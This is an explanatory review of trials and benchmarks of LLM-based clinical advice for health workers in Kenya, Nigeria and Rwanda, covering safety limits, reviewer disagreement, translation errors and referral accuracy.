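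The trial also cannot rule out rare harm, even though reviewers found that the tool caused none of the events. If an event occurs in none of n patients, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its rate is roughly 3/n. For 4,693 patients, this is about one in 1,560. A health service with a million visits a year could therefore have up to 640 serious harms from the tool, and reviewers might still find none in a trial of this size. This limit also assumes that reviewers can recognise such a harm, which is difficult after a false green.

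Showing that a tool is safe enough requires a non-inferiority trial with a margin set in advance, such as the 30% used in the ePOCT+ trials. The Kenyan trial had no such margin. If a 30% margin were applied afterwards, the adjusted result for treatment failure would meet it, with an upper limit of 1.08, but a simple interval around the raw odds ratio would not, because it reaches about 1.4. The interval for death or admission extends to 1.94, which is far too wide to meet the margin.

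Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues describe a command in the statistics program Stata for planning non-inferiority trials. By the usual formula, ruling out a 30% relative rise from a 0.4% rate of death or admission would take about 87,000 patients, or 130,000 with a design effect of 1.5. Proving safety on these outcomes would therefore take about as many patients as proving benefit.

The trial would still probably have revealed frequent serious harm from the tool. Its safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial, and the staff who looked for adverse events did not work for Penda. The trial was less likely to reveal rarer harms. Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved, told WEMU that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active."

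### Two weeks, an older model and well-run clinics

A 14-day follow-up suits infections but misses many other problems. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy she saw well after the trial, who had a fever and a stuffy nose that she took for a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says the boy would have gone home without the alert. His cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and a phone call on day 14 could have recorded a success. Untreated high blood pressure takes even longer to do visible damage. Agweyu and colleagues also raise the risk that clinicians who come to rely on the tool will gradually lose skill, which would take longer than 14 days to show.

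The model is also out of date. OpenAI reported in its July 2025 account of the Penda project that scores on HealthBench, its test of how well models answer health questions, had doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3. A newer model might miss fewer problems and raise fewer pointless alerts. But the panel already rated 92% of the advice behind red alerts as safe and appropriate, and clinicians followed only a fifth of it in full. Improving that advice further may not help patients much unless clinicians follow more of it. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching and rankings seemed to help in the earlier study.

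Penda's clinics are private and urban, and the company already audits care and gives clinicians regular feedback. Agweyu and colleagues think this left little room for improvement and that the same tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. That is plausible where the main problem is a lack of knowledge. But a rural nurse may lack the tests or drugs that the advice calls for, and may find unsafe recommendations harder to spot. Rural patients may also differ from those in the trial, only 1.5% of whom were over 55.

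A trial would also need fewer patients in clinics where treatment fails more often. If treatment failed for 10% of patients in a group of rural clinics and the odds ratio there were also 0.77, the failure rate would fall to about 7.9%, or 21 fewer failures per 1,000 patients instead of five. With the same formula and design effect, researchers would need just under 9,000 patients to detect this, fewer than the Kenyan trial enrolled.

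## AI second opinions in Nigeria, checked against physicians and laboratory tests

The experts who rated notes in the Kenyan trial had never met the patients, so they could not tell what a clinician had failed to ask or record. A study in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, avoided this problem by having a physician also examine every patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading an LLM's advice. The physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

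The health workers were CHEWs, who often run rural public clinics in Nigeria, so they resemble rural staff more closely than Penda's clinical officers do. But the clinics were private and urban.

### Two consultations for every patient

The study ran from 30 January to 26 May 2025 at two clinics owned by the company EHA Clinics. CHEWs see most patients at one clinic, and physicians see most at the other. For the study, all 660 patients saw both a CHEW and a physician.

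1. A CHEW examines the patient and enters the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and plan in the EMR. She can make a drug conditional on a test, for example a malaria drug only if the malaria test is positive.
2. The EMR sends her note to an LLM and displays its advice. She revises the plan or leaves it as it is, and the EMR keeps both versions.
3. A physician examines the same patient independently, orders tests and provides the treatment.
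4. Research staff offer extra tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with matching symptoms. The results arrive after the patient has gone home, so they cannot influence the physician's plan.
5. That evening or the next day, the physician reads all the results and rates the CHEW's two plans, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing which came after the advice.

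For ethical reasons, nobody carried out the CHEWs' plans, so the study cannot show whether patients would have recovered faster with the tool. The CHEWs also worked without some everyday pressures, since no patient could insist on an injection and the clinic earned nothing from their prescriptions.

Each comparison is between two plans by the same CHEW for the same patient, so differences between groups of patients cannot distort it, as they probably did in the raw figures from Kenya. But no group of CHEWs revised its plans without advice, so part of any improvement could have come from reviewing the plans a second time.

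The trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* by Abaluck (2025), identifies the model as a September 2024 version of o1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The researchers did not train it on local records. They instructed it to give short, practical feedback and listed the seven tests the clinic could do. They also ruled out scans, discouraged unnecessary tests and noted that patients rarely come back for a second visit. These instructions should have prevented some advice of the kind that clinicians in Pinggu could not follow.

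Because of an error in the EMR, physicians in the first weeks always read the CHEW's original plan before the revised one. Physicians rated whichever plan they read first more harshly, so those ratings would have made the LLM look better than it was. The researchers discarded them, which left 491 patients, and the main analysis uses physicians' ratings for 450 of these. Comparisons that do not depend on anyone's opinion use all 660 patients.

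The patients were difficult cases for community health extension workers (CHEWs), who said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. Physicians considered a quarter of the blinded sample seriously ill. Abaluck and colleagues argue that CHEWs in understaffed public clinics see such patients anyway.

### Happy users and unreported errors

Besides the prescriptions, CHEWs changed the diagnosis for 41% of patients and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the advice had helped them provide better care.

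The CHEWs reported a medical error in the advice after only 0.5% of visits. But when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered (56%) agreed that the LLM had made errors. The 0.5% amounts to about three visits, which could involve at most three CHEWs, so most of the ten had presumably noticed errors without reporting them. Anyone who reported an error had to describe it, so answering "no" was less work. These reports are as weak a guide to safety as the thumbs-up ratings at Penda.

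In the exit survey, 17 of 19 CHEWs said they trusted the tool's advice, so at least eight trusted it while believing it had made errors. Eight of 18 found its advice too long, and eight of 18 found it too vague.

### How the four yardsticks compare

In an analysis plan written before the trial, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) named four main outcomes: any treatment error, a severe error, which treatment plan was better, and whether treatment matched the laboratory results. They also planned to compare the CHEWs' treatment plans with the physicians' and to have academic doctors review the records. The table gives one result for each way of judging the treatment plans. Its 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

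| Who or what judged the plans | Problem measured | CHEWs' first plans | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 points (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Academic reviewers, 59 selected patients | Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 points (−24.4 to −7.2) |
| On-site physicians, the same 59 patients | Any treatment error | 93.2% | −3.6 points (−13.0 to 5.8) |
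| Laboratory tests for three conditions | Wrong treatment for the condition | 7.4% | −0.4 points (−1.2 to 0.4) |
| Physicians' own plans, 660 patients | A drug the physician chose is missing | 65.6% | −1.4 points (−3.0 to 0.2) |

Only the academic reviewers saw a large improvement, and they looked at the fewest patients.

### What the on-site physicians saw

The 64% error rate reflects a strict standard. Physicians judged whether the treatment was completely appropriate, and omitting advice to rest was enough for a plan to fail. Still, about 40% of plans lacked a necessary diagnosis, drug or instruction, and about a fifth included a wrong or unnecessary drug.

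Slightly fewer treatment plans were incomplete after the AI's advice. The share missing a drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the share missing instructions fell by 2.2 points. Diagnoses did not improve. Tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

Unlike the Kenyan trial, this comparison is precise enough to rule out a large effect on its main measure. The physicians' ratings are not compatible with a gain of eight percentage points, roughly what Korom and colleagues found for AI Consult, although that study used a different tool, staff and definition of an error.

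Physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose if the CHEW's plan replaced their own. The researchers built them a scale from worked examples. On this scale, a child given an unnecessary antibiotic loses about five hours. Diarrhoea follows in 23% of cases, lasts four days on average and reduces quality of life by 18.8%, which gives 0.23 × 96 hours × 0.188, or about four hours. The burden of taking the medicine accounts for the rest. A child in septic shock who is not given the right antibiotics loses 28 years.

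On this scale, the CHEWs' first plans would have led to an average loss of 1,018 hours, or about six weeks, per patient. The advice reduced this loss by six days, but the interval ranges from a 35-day reduction to a 23-day increase. A few extreme cases can dominate such an average.

The researchers therefore also counted severe errors, defined by the worst 5% of losses in the first plans. Their rate fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about four patients in 450, and the interval just includes no effect. Abaluck and colleagues suggest the benefit may be concentrated in a few visits where the potential for harm is high. That would be valuable in a rural clinic, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

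Prejudice against AI does not seem to explain the physicians' lack of enthusiasm. When they guessed which plan was the revised one, they were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. But they tended to prefer the plan they believed came from the LLM, and adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

### What the laboratory tests found

A laboratory result does not depend on a physician's opinion. The next table shows how many patients had each condition and how many of them the CHEWs and physicians planned to test. "Normal" includes patients who tested negative and patients who needed no test because they had no relevant symptoms.

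| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive test | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tests CHEWs planned for them, before and after the advice | 13, then 12 | 2, then 3 | 4, then 5 |
| Tests physicians planned for them | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients with a normal result | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Tests CHEWs planned for them, before and after the advice | 300, then 278 | 25, then 38 | 37, then 60 |
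| Tests physicians planned for them | 129 | 11 | 16 |

CHEWs tested far too often for malaria, and the advice led them to drop 22 tests that would have been negative. This is the clearest success in the laboratory data, but among the patients seen after the EMR error had been fixed, the reduction was only 1.4 points and could be due to chance.

One CHEW also misread good advice from the LLM, which was to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. She removed the test, which would have been positive, and kept the malaria drug.

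For the other two conditions, the LLM's extra tests found few additional sick patients. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests (3.7%) was positive. Offering the test to every adult with suitable symptoms, together with the physicians' own tests, identified anaemia in 11% of the adults in the analysis. The LLM was therefore worse than a simple list of symptoms at choosing whom to test. One of the 15 extra urine tests was positive. At 50 cents each, these tests cost $7.50 to find one infection, which might well be worth paying, but a single case is a weak basis for the estimate.

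Physicians missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, as many as the CHEWs missed on their own. The physicians' advantage was that they ordered fewer unnecessary tests. For anaemia, a tool that matched a CHEW's plan to a physician's would therefore have helped almost nobody.

Treatment for the three conditions hardly changed. CHEWs had little room to improve here because they usually planned to give the drug only if a test was positive. They also knew that researchers would check their plans, so overtreatment may be more common in ordinary practice.

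### Why the academic reviewers disagreed

The academic reviewers were three doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them rated each of the 59 cases. The researchers had chosen cases in which the on-site physician had found serious harm in the first plan or a large difference between the two plans, so the academic reviewers' ratings are weak evidence about the average patient.

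However, the selection cannot explain why two groups of doctors disagreed about the same 59 patients. When asked which plan would do less harm, the academics chose the revised plan more often than the original, by 25 percentage points. The on-site physicians favoured the original by seven points, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups agreed hardly more often than expected by chance on whether a plan would cause short-term harm.

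Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases and think patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure account for much of the difference. For example, the paper includes a sample LLM reply about a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The CHEW plans to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The LLM first recommends measuring her blood pressure again and, if it is still high, treating it before starting the painkiller. An academic reading the record could reasonably credit the revised plan with preventing a stroke years later.

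The physician who met the woman might give it less credit. She came about her leg. Treating high blood pressure usually means years of pills and follow-up checks, and patients rarely return to this clinic. According to a copy of the trial record on the website Syfrah, the study did not enrol people who came for a blood pressure check, so patients like her had come for some other reason. A physician might also know from talking to a patient that she could not afford the drugs or had stopped taking them before.

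Another possibility is that the academics were right. They had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better than physicians who were concentrating on the day's complaint. Nobody followed the patients long enough to settle the question. A study could do so by checking, a year later, how many were still taking treatment and had lower blood pressure.

The LLM was instructed to mention high blood pressure only when there were signs of severe heart disease, "as it is a low priority." The advice the academics seem to have valued most therefore went against the researchers' instructions. If the academics are right, a model that followed its instructions more closely would have provided worse care.

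The other explanation is that the academics, like the Kenyan experts, lacked facts that the CHEWs left out of their notes. In Kano, however, the academics also had the physician's note and the laboratory results, and they found a serious error by the physician in only two cases. They knew much of what the physician knew, except what was not written down, so missing facts can explain only part of the disagreement.

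An earlier preprint of the paper concludes that there is a gap between reviews of records and "real-world clinical relevance". The study shows that the choice of reviewer can change the verdict. But the two groups of reviewers differed both in training and in whether they had seen the patient, and 59 unusual cases cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

### Do CHEWs pick out the good advice?

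A tool that was often wrong might still be useful if CHEWs could recognise good advice. To find out whether they did, the researchers had another LLM, GPT-5, split the advice into separate recommendations, compare each with the physician's plan, and judge whether the CHEW had followed it. In the figures below, a "helpful" change would have brought the CHEW's plan closer to the physician's, and an "unhelpful" one would have taken it further away.

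The LLM recommended 3.76 changes per patient. Of these, 1.98 were helpful, 1.32 were unhelpful and 0.45 had no clear direction. CHEWs followed 37% of the helpful recommendations (0.74 per patient) and 34% (calculated from unrounded figures) of the unhelpful ones (0.44 per patient).

If CHEWs had followed the same 34% of recommendations overall but chosen them at random, they would have made 67 helpful changes and 45 unhelpful ones per 100 patients. They actually made 74 helpful changes and 44 unhelpful ones, so their judgement added seven helpful changes and avoided one unhelpful one.

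The overall percentages hide large differences between kinds of advice, however.

| Kind of change | Helpful, per patient | Share followed | Unhelpful, per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.49 | 52% | 0.43 | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.37 | 48% | 0.49 | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.36 | 34% | 0.16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 0.73 | 24% | 0.22 | 23% |
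| All | 1.98 | 37% | 1.32 | 34% |

CHEWs filtered recommendations about drugs and advice to patients, though imperfectly. They could barely distinguish good from bad recommendations about tests, and most of the LLM's clear suggestions about tests were unhelpful. They also ignored three quarters of the helpful suggestions about history and examination, the largest group. Acting on these suggestions means going back to the patient with another question, which takes more effort than editing a prescription.

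The CHEWs' plans remained so different from the physicians' because the net gains were small. For prescriptions, CHEWs made 0.25 helpful changes and 0.15 unhelpful ones per patient, a net gain of one change for every ten patients. Before the advice, each plan included an average of 1.7 drugs that the physician had not chosen and omitted 1.1 that the physician had chosen. This comparison relies on the researchers' own grouping of the drugs, and by this measure the small net gain disappears, because the revised plans contained slightly more drugs that the physician had not chosen.

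All of this assumes that the physician's plan was correct, which it clearly was not for anaemia. GPT-5's labels are uncertain too. In September, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) presented slides with the same title as the registry entry. The slides give a preliminary count of 2.83 recommended changes per patient, of which 1.38 were helpful and 0.73 unhelpful. The final count has almost twice as many unhelpful changes for the same advice. A similar recount could easily change the small gap between 37% and 34%.

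### Replacing the CHEW's observations with the physician's

The LLM's advice might have been poor because the CHEWs' notes were poor. To test this after the trial, the researchers replaced each CHEW's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, but kept the CHEW's diagnosis and plan. They sent the edited notes to the LLM with the original instructions and had GPT-5 label the new advice.

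The LLM's advice about tests improved after the switch. Helpful recommendations rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its suggestions about tests had been more likely to move a plan away from the physician's than towards it, but after the switch they were slightly more likely to move it closer.

Advice about prescriptions barely changed. With better observations, the LLM made 1.25 unhelpful recommendations per patient across all kinds of advice, compared with 1.32 before. This reduction of about 6% is small enough to be due to chance.

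In one respect, this test favors finding an improvement, because the physician's plan and observations came from the same examination. Advice based on those observations should resemble the plan more closely even if both the advice and the plan are wrong. The small improvement suggests that giving this LLM a better note would not have been enough.

But the test probably understates the value of a good examination. The CHEW's own diagnosis stayed in the edited note and could still have misled the LLM. A CHEW who had noticed what the physician noticed might also have written a different plan. The physicians' notes may have been incomplete too. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell whether the remaining unhelpful advice came from missing information or from how the LLM interpreted the information it had.

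### From Kano to a rural clinic

In the World Bank's edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That is reasonable for the tool they tested, but the tool used o1-mini, a small model that is now two years old. A stronger model might make fewer unhelpful recommendations, but it would still depend on community health extension workers to go back and ask the questions it suggested.

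EHA's CHEWs were better trained than average, as Sautmann and colleagues note, and the company already had rules against overusing antibiotics and malaria drugs. CHEWs elsewhere may make more mistakes that an LLM could correct. But the first plans in Kano already contained many mistakes, and the LLM's advice corrected few of them.

The study took place in the dry months, when only 2.6% of patients had malaria, so dropping tests did little harm. Of the 23 malaria tests with known results that the CHEWs dropped, one was positive. If 30% of those patients had been infected, as could happen in a rainy season, the same changes would have missed about seven cases. The LLM might have given different advice if the notes or instructions had mentioned the season, but nobody has tested this.

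For a nurse or CHEW working alone, the most important decision is often whether to send the patient to hospital. The analysis plan included comparing the CHEWs' referral decisions with the physicians', before and after the advice, but the paper does not report the result. The plan also included asking the academic reviewers whether the LLM had made any mistakes. The paper does not report their answers either, so there is no expert count of harmful advice in Kano to compare with the 7.8% of replies in Kenya.

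## AI advice for community health workers in Rwanda and Nigeria

The CHEWs in Kano had a three-year diploma, a computer and an EMR, whereas Rwanda's community health workers (CHWs) have a smartphone at most. *Implementation of Big Data Analytics for Diabetes Management* (2026) describes the CHWs as volunteers without formal medical education. The health ministry gives them targeted training in conditions such as malaria. In a written test, LLMs answered these workers' questions better than Rwandan doctors and nurses did. But in a later study of real consultations, the workers' own referral decisions seem to have been right so often that no LLM could improve on them.

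### Speaking instead of typing

A community health worker visiting a sick child at home is unlikely to type a clinical note, so the tools tested in Rwanda and Nigeria take speech instead, which in Rwanda means Kinyarwanda. In Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026), Audace Niyonkuru, head of the Kigali AI company Digital Umuganda, calls tools that don't work in the language a serious barrier to care. He has a commercial interest because his company builds Kinyarwanda software, but his point is hard to dispute.

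Developers have some general Kinyarwanda text to train on, but very little of it records patients describing an illness. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on software that sorts patients' messages by urgency, cites a Kinyarwanda collection of 481 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The project lacks 3,000 independently written clinical sentences in patients' own words, which nobody can collect from the web.

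Internet access is another obstacle. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) reports that more than 10% of people in Zambia live outside mobile broadband coverage. Ordinary phone calls need no internet, and the social enterprise Viamo has used them to offer Zambians a general AI assistant. But its speech software handled only English, the first language of about 2% of the population.

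A user with little training may also find it hard to judge the advice. Abaluck and colleagues found that even the CHEWs in Kano followed unhelpful recommendations almost as often as helpful ones. A volunteer would probably be no better at telling them apart.

### What Rwandan health workers asked

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. The researchers trained 101 community health workers (CHWs) in four districts to describe a typical patient, what they as CHWs had done and what they wanted to know. Over three weeks, the CHWs recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda. Nurses rejected 1,534, for example because a recording was inaudible or lacked details that a clinician would need. Of the remaining 5,609, about a fifth concerned malaria and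 about a seventh concerned the health of mothers and newborns.

Five LLMs wrote answers, as did 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses from Rwanda. For a random sample of questions, six senior Rwandan doctors then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information, likelihood of harm and fit with local conditions. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the raters could not agree, leaving 506.

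In English, Google's Gemini-2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53 and o3-mini 4.49. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. The general practitioners scored about 3.7.

The doctors' answers were short, which partly explains the gap. They scored fairly well on leaving out irrelevant content (4.02) but badly on including everything important (3.38). The paper's sample question comes from a CHW looking after a 52-year-old woman who weighs 38 kg and became distressed during a genocide commemoration. The clinician replies in a few lines that she may have post-traumatic stress disorder and needs a psychiatrist. Gemini's reply, at more than 600 words, recommends mental health services only after covering breathing exercises and how to listen. It also discusses her low weight and the CHW's own wellbeing.

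Raters could reasonably prefer the longer answer, which also mentioned that the woman might be malnourished, but the short one might be more useful to a community health worker sitting beside her. The paper does not mention hiding who wrote each answer from the raters, and even if this was hidden, they could probably have guessed from the style.

Average scores are also a poor measure of rare dangers. An LLM could average 4.5 and still give a few answers that would kill someone. Unlike the safety review in Kenya, the paper does not report how many answers were harmful. The ratings are public, so other researchers could count the harmful answers.

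### A small gap on clean text

The LLMs received and answered 105 of the 506 questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, still above the clinicians. The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek R1, which it includes among the four but elsewhere describes as unable to work in Kinyarwanda. The questions differed between the two languages, though the researchers chose both sets at random.

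An AI reply costs 0.44 US cents in Kinyarwanda and 0.35 in English because the models break Kinyarwanda into more tokens, an average of 1,173 per reply compared with 905. The difference in cost hardly matters. A nurse's answer cost $3.80 and a general practitioner's $5.43, both of which Rutunda and colleagues think are more than a real service would pay.

The gap of 0.15 points measures how well the models handle clean, written Kinyarwanda. The researchers told the CHWs to record in a quiet place and to include details such as the patient's age. Linguists then corrected the software's transcripts against the recordings and checked every translation. A CHW using such a tool in a village would have no linguist to correct the transcript before it went to the LLM.

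### How a lost syllable can keep a child at home

In Kinyarwanda, a prefix can make a verb negative. *Anywa amazi* means "she drinks water", and *ntanywa amazi* means "she does not drink water". In a hypothetical case, a community health worker visits a three-year-old girl who has had a fever for two days and has tested positive for malaria.

1. The mother says that the girl does not drink water. Rain is falling on a metal roof, and the phone is on a table across the room.
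2. The speech software misses the first two letters of the verb and writes *anywa amazi*.
3. The translation software turns this into "she drinks water". The translation is correct, so checking it against the transcript would reveal nothing.
4. The LLM reads about a girl with malaria who is drinking and has no danger signs. It recommends malaria tablets at home and a visit to the health centre if she stops drinking. This would be good advice for the girl in the transcript.
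5. The software translates the advice into fluent Kinyarwanda. The CHW gives the mother the tablets.

Under WHO guidelines, a child who cannot drink needs urgent referral. The community health worker's only chance to catch the error is the sentence in the advice about what to do if the girl stops drinking. The worker might realise that the girl has already stopped, or might take the sentence for a routine warning.

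A rule-based system would require a yes or no answer on whether the child can drink. An LLM tool could similarly read the danger signs back to the CHW before giving advice. This would lengthen the visit a little but catch errors from the speech software or the translation.

Nobody has published how often errors like this happen in Rwanda, but the benchmark provides some evidence about translation. Digital Umuganda's own software translated the first 2,784 questions, and linguists left only 586 (21%) of them unchanged. GPT-4o translated the rest, and the linguists left 2,711 (96%) of those unchanged. Many of the corrections may have been trivial, but linguists may also be more likely to miss a mistake in GPT-4o's smoother English. Rutunda and colleagues do not report how accurate the original speech transcripts were.

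### Recorded visits in Nyabihu and Musanze

A study in two north-western districts of Rwanda used real consultations, which software transcribed and translated. The plan, set out in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), was to randomly select 50 CHWs in Nyabihu, a largely rural district where CHWs use a rule-based phone app, and 50 in Musanze, where they still use paper guidelines. The target was 800 recorded consultations.

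Each community health worker (CHW) would treat the patient as usual while a phone recorded the conversation. Software would transcribe the recording and translate it into English. The researchers would then remove the CHW's decision and send the transcript to GPT-4, which would decide whether to refer the patient, list five possible diagnoses and propose a treatment plan. Panels of three Rwandan general practitioners would judge from the transcript whether the patient should have gone to a health facility. The main outcome would be how often the CHW and GPT-4 each agreed with the panel.

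PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) describes a "silent" trial, in which community health workers (CHWs) would never see the LLM's output, so it could not harm anyone. It explains that the health ministry's partners wanted the trial because the preset questions that CHWs follow lead them to refer some patients too late and others unnecessarily.

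Menon and colleagues had assumed that CHWs would make the right decision 73.3% of the time, and hoped to detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points. Miller (2025), in a later edition of a newsletter that maps 38 AI programmes for CHWs, reports what appears to be this study's outcome: the CHWs' referral decisions were right 97.9% of the time, and the best LLM came close but did not beat them. This result seems to have been a surprise. The evidence for such an important number is weak, because it comes from a secondary source that leaves out the details needed to interpret it.

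If the figure is right, the original assumption was far too low. The 73.3% came from the benchmark and measured how well general practitioners' written answers matched medical consensus. Deciding whether a child with a cough should go to the health centre is a narrower task, and CHWs have a national protocol for it. CHWs could also ask whatever they wanted to know in the benchmark, so it probably contained more of the cases they found difficult.

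The study also left out many of the hardest decisions. CHWs did not enrol patients with emergencies or injuries, or those who could not or would not go to a health centre if referred. Distance or lack of money may keep patients in this last group from going, whatever the CHW recommends.

The panels' verdicts also have a weakness, because the doctors worked from the same transcript as the LLM. If the transcript wrongly recorded that the three-year-old was drinking, they would probably agree with the LLM that she could stay at home. A CHW who had seen the girl and rightly referred her would be marked wrong. The researchers planned to check a fifth of the recordings against their transcripts and to accept an error rate of up to 15%. If this refers to words, a 300-word conversation could contain almost 45 mistakes and still pass.

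A recording also misses anything that nobody says aloud. A CHW may see that a child is limp or struggling to breathe but not mention it to the mother. *KinyaMed* avoids comparing its software with WHO's emergency triage manual for a similar reason, as the manual relies on signs found by examining the child.

To address some of these problems, Menon and colleagues also planned to have the panels judge each referral again after learning how the patient was doing on day 5 or day 14. Those results would be more informative than the 97.9% figure.

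### What a wrong referral costs

A community health worker carries few drugs and can do few tests, so her most important decision is often whether to send a patient to the health centre. A nurse there may correct a wrong diagnosis that might go uncorrected if the patient stayed at home.

Referring a child unnecessarily can mean that a rural family has to pay the fare, lose a day's work and find someone to look after the other children. It also adds a patient to the nurse's queue. A missed referral delays treatment while the illness gets worse. The family may later have to make the same journey at night, with a much sicker child and in a more expensive vehicle, or the child may die.

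The percentage of correct decisions gives the two mistakes equal weight. As a hypothetical example, two tools each assess 100 sick children, 4 of whom need the health centre.

| | Cautious tool | Sparing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Children referred | 30 | 8 |
| Unnecessary journeys | 26 | 5 |
| Sick children kept at home | 0 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 94% |

The tool that refers fewer children scores much higher on accuracy, but it misses a child who needed care. The more cautious tool identifies that child but leads to 21 more unnecessary journeys. Most people would accept 21 bus fares to save a life, but perhaps not 21 full days of walking for children who would have recovered within days anyway.

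An accuracy of 97.9% could hide a similar problem. It means about 17 wrong decisions in 800 consultations. If 40 of the patients needed referral and all 17 errors were missed referrals, the CHWs would have missed over 40% of those patients. If all 17 were unnecessary referrals, they would have missed none. Menon and colleagues planned to report the two kinds of error separately, and a ministry should look at those figures before deciding that CHWs need no help.

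Too many referrals can also leave sick children without care, because families stop acting on them. If half of families followed the cautious tool's referrals, but 80% followed the sparing tool's because it makes few unnecessary ones, the cautious tool would get an average of two of the four sick children to the health centre, and the sparing tool 2.4. These percentages are hypothetical, but the ePOCT+ studies did find a low rate of completed hospital referrals.

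A fall in referrals is not necessarily an improvement. CHW Central (2026), a website about CHW programmes, reports that referrals fell by about 24% after Rwandan CHWs received a digital screening tool, and describes many patients as safely managed at home. The evaluation itself, *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* (2026), is more cautious and recommends close follow-up to find patients who get worse.

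### CHEWA: advice by phone

In Nigeria, PATH and Viamo have tested the Community Health Extension Worker Assistant (CHEWA), a toll-free number that these workers can call from a basic phone without internet access. The worker asks about a patient and hears an LLM's answer. *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones* (Okeke, 2025) describes Viamo's general assistant, in which software turns the caller's speech into text for the model and reads the reply aloud. CHEWA presumably works in much the same way.

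PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) presents the LLM phone line as a substitute for calling a doctor. It cites an earlier study in southern Nigeria in which community health extension workers (CHEWs) did well when they could call a physician. Doctors are scarce and an LLM can take any number of calls, but a doctor would also know when to ask follow-up questions, such as whether a sick child is drinking.

Unlike the Rwandan CHWs, the community health extension workers (CHEWs) in the Nigerian trial hear the advice and can act on it. According to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), 100 CHEWs in Kano and Oyo states were to use the hotline for about 3,000 patients, starting on 26 June 2025. Medical experts would read the transcripts the same day. If they found unsafe advice, one would phone a correction to the CHEW, who would try to reach the patient and correct the treatment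 plan.

PATH does not appear to have published results by early October 2026. Its announcement does not mention a comparison group, so the trial may show how often the advice was safe without showing whether patients did better. One aim is to reduce unnecessary referrals, and the researchers would need to follow up the patients who stayed at home to know whether the trial achieved this.

The announcement also does not specify which languages the line supports. Most people in Kano speak Hausa, and most in Oyo speak Yoruba. If CHEWA works only in English, a CHEW has to translate the patient's complaint before she calls. This avoids the need for translation software, but her summary may leave out an important detail.

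Spoken advice has to be short. Gemini's reply about the distressed woman would take more than four minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and the listener could not look back to check a dose. A shorter answer is easier to remember but has less room for warnings.

The same-day review is a sensible precaution for 3,000 patients, but if the reviewers see only the transcript, they have the same blind spot as the panels in Rwanda. Same-day review would also be difficult to sustain in a national service. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 CHWs asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their own raters. If a health ministry adopted the phone line without the reviewers, the service would be less safe than the one PATH tested.

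## Incomplete records and models trained on other populations

The Rwandan doctors who judged referrals had only a transcript, and software in a clinic depends on the record in the same way. If a nurse doesn't count a patient's breaths, retraining the model can't recover the missing number. A model can also fail when the record is perfect, because it learned from patients, equipment and habits unlike those in the clinic. These problems need different remedies, but the usual remedy for the second, training the model on local data, requires good records.

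### How much is missing from clinic records

Estimates of how many records are incomplete vary widely. *Completeness of Paper-Based Clinical Records as a Dimension of Clinical Record Quality*, a study of South African public hospitals, cites research that puts the share at 20% to 60% in low- and middle-income countries and at 30% to 70% in sub-Saharan Africa. The underlying studies presumably counted different things, since a record can be called incomplete for lacking a signature or a pulse reading. *Assessing completeness of patient medical records of surgical and obstetric patients* reports that in northern Tanzania, 32% of the records of patients with sepsis or an infected surgical wound were missing entirely when researchers came to assess them.

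Observing visits is a more reliable way to tell whether clinicians measured vital signs than checking the records. Clinicians in the Tanzanian ePOCT+ trial often guessed answers that the app required, so a child's record could include a breathing rate that nobody had measured.

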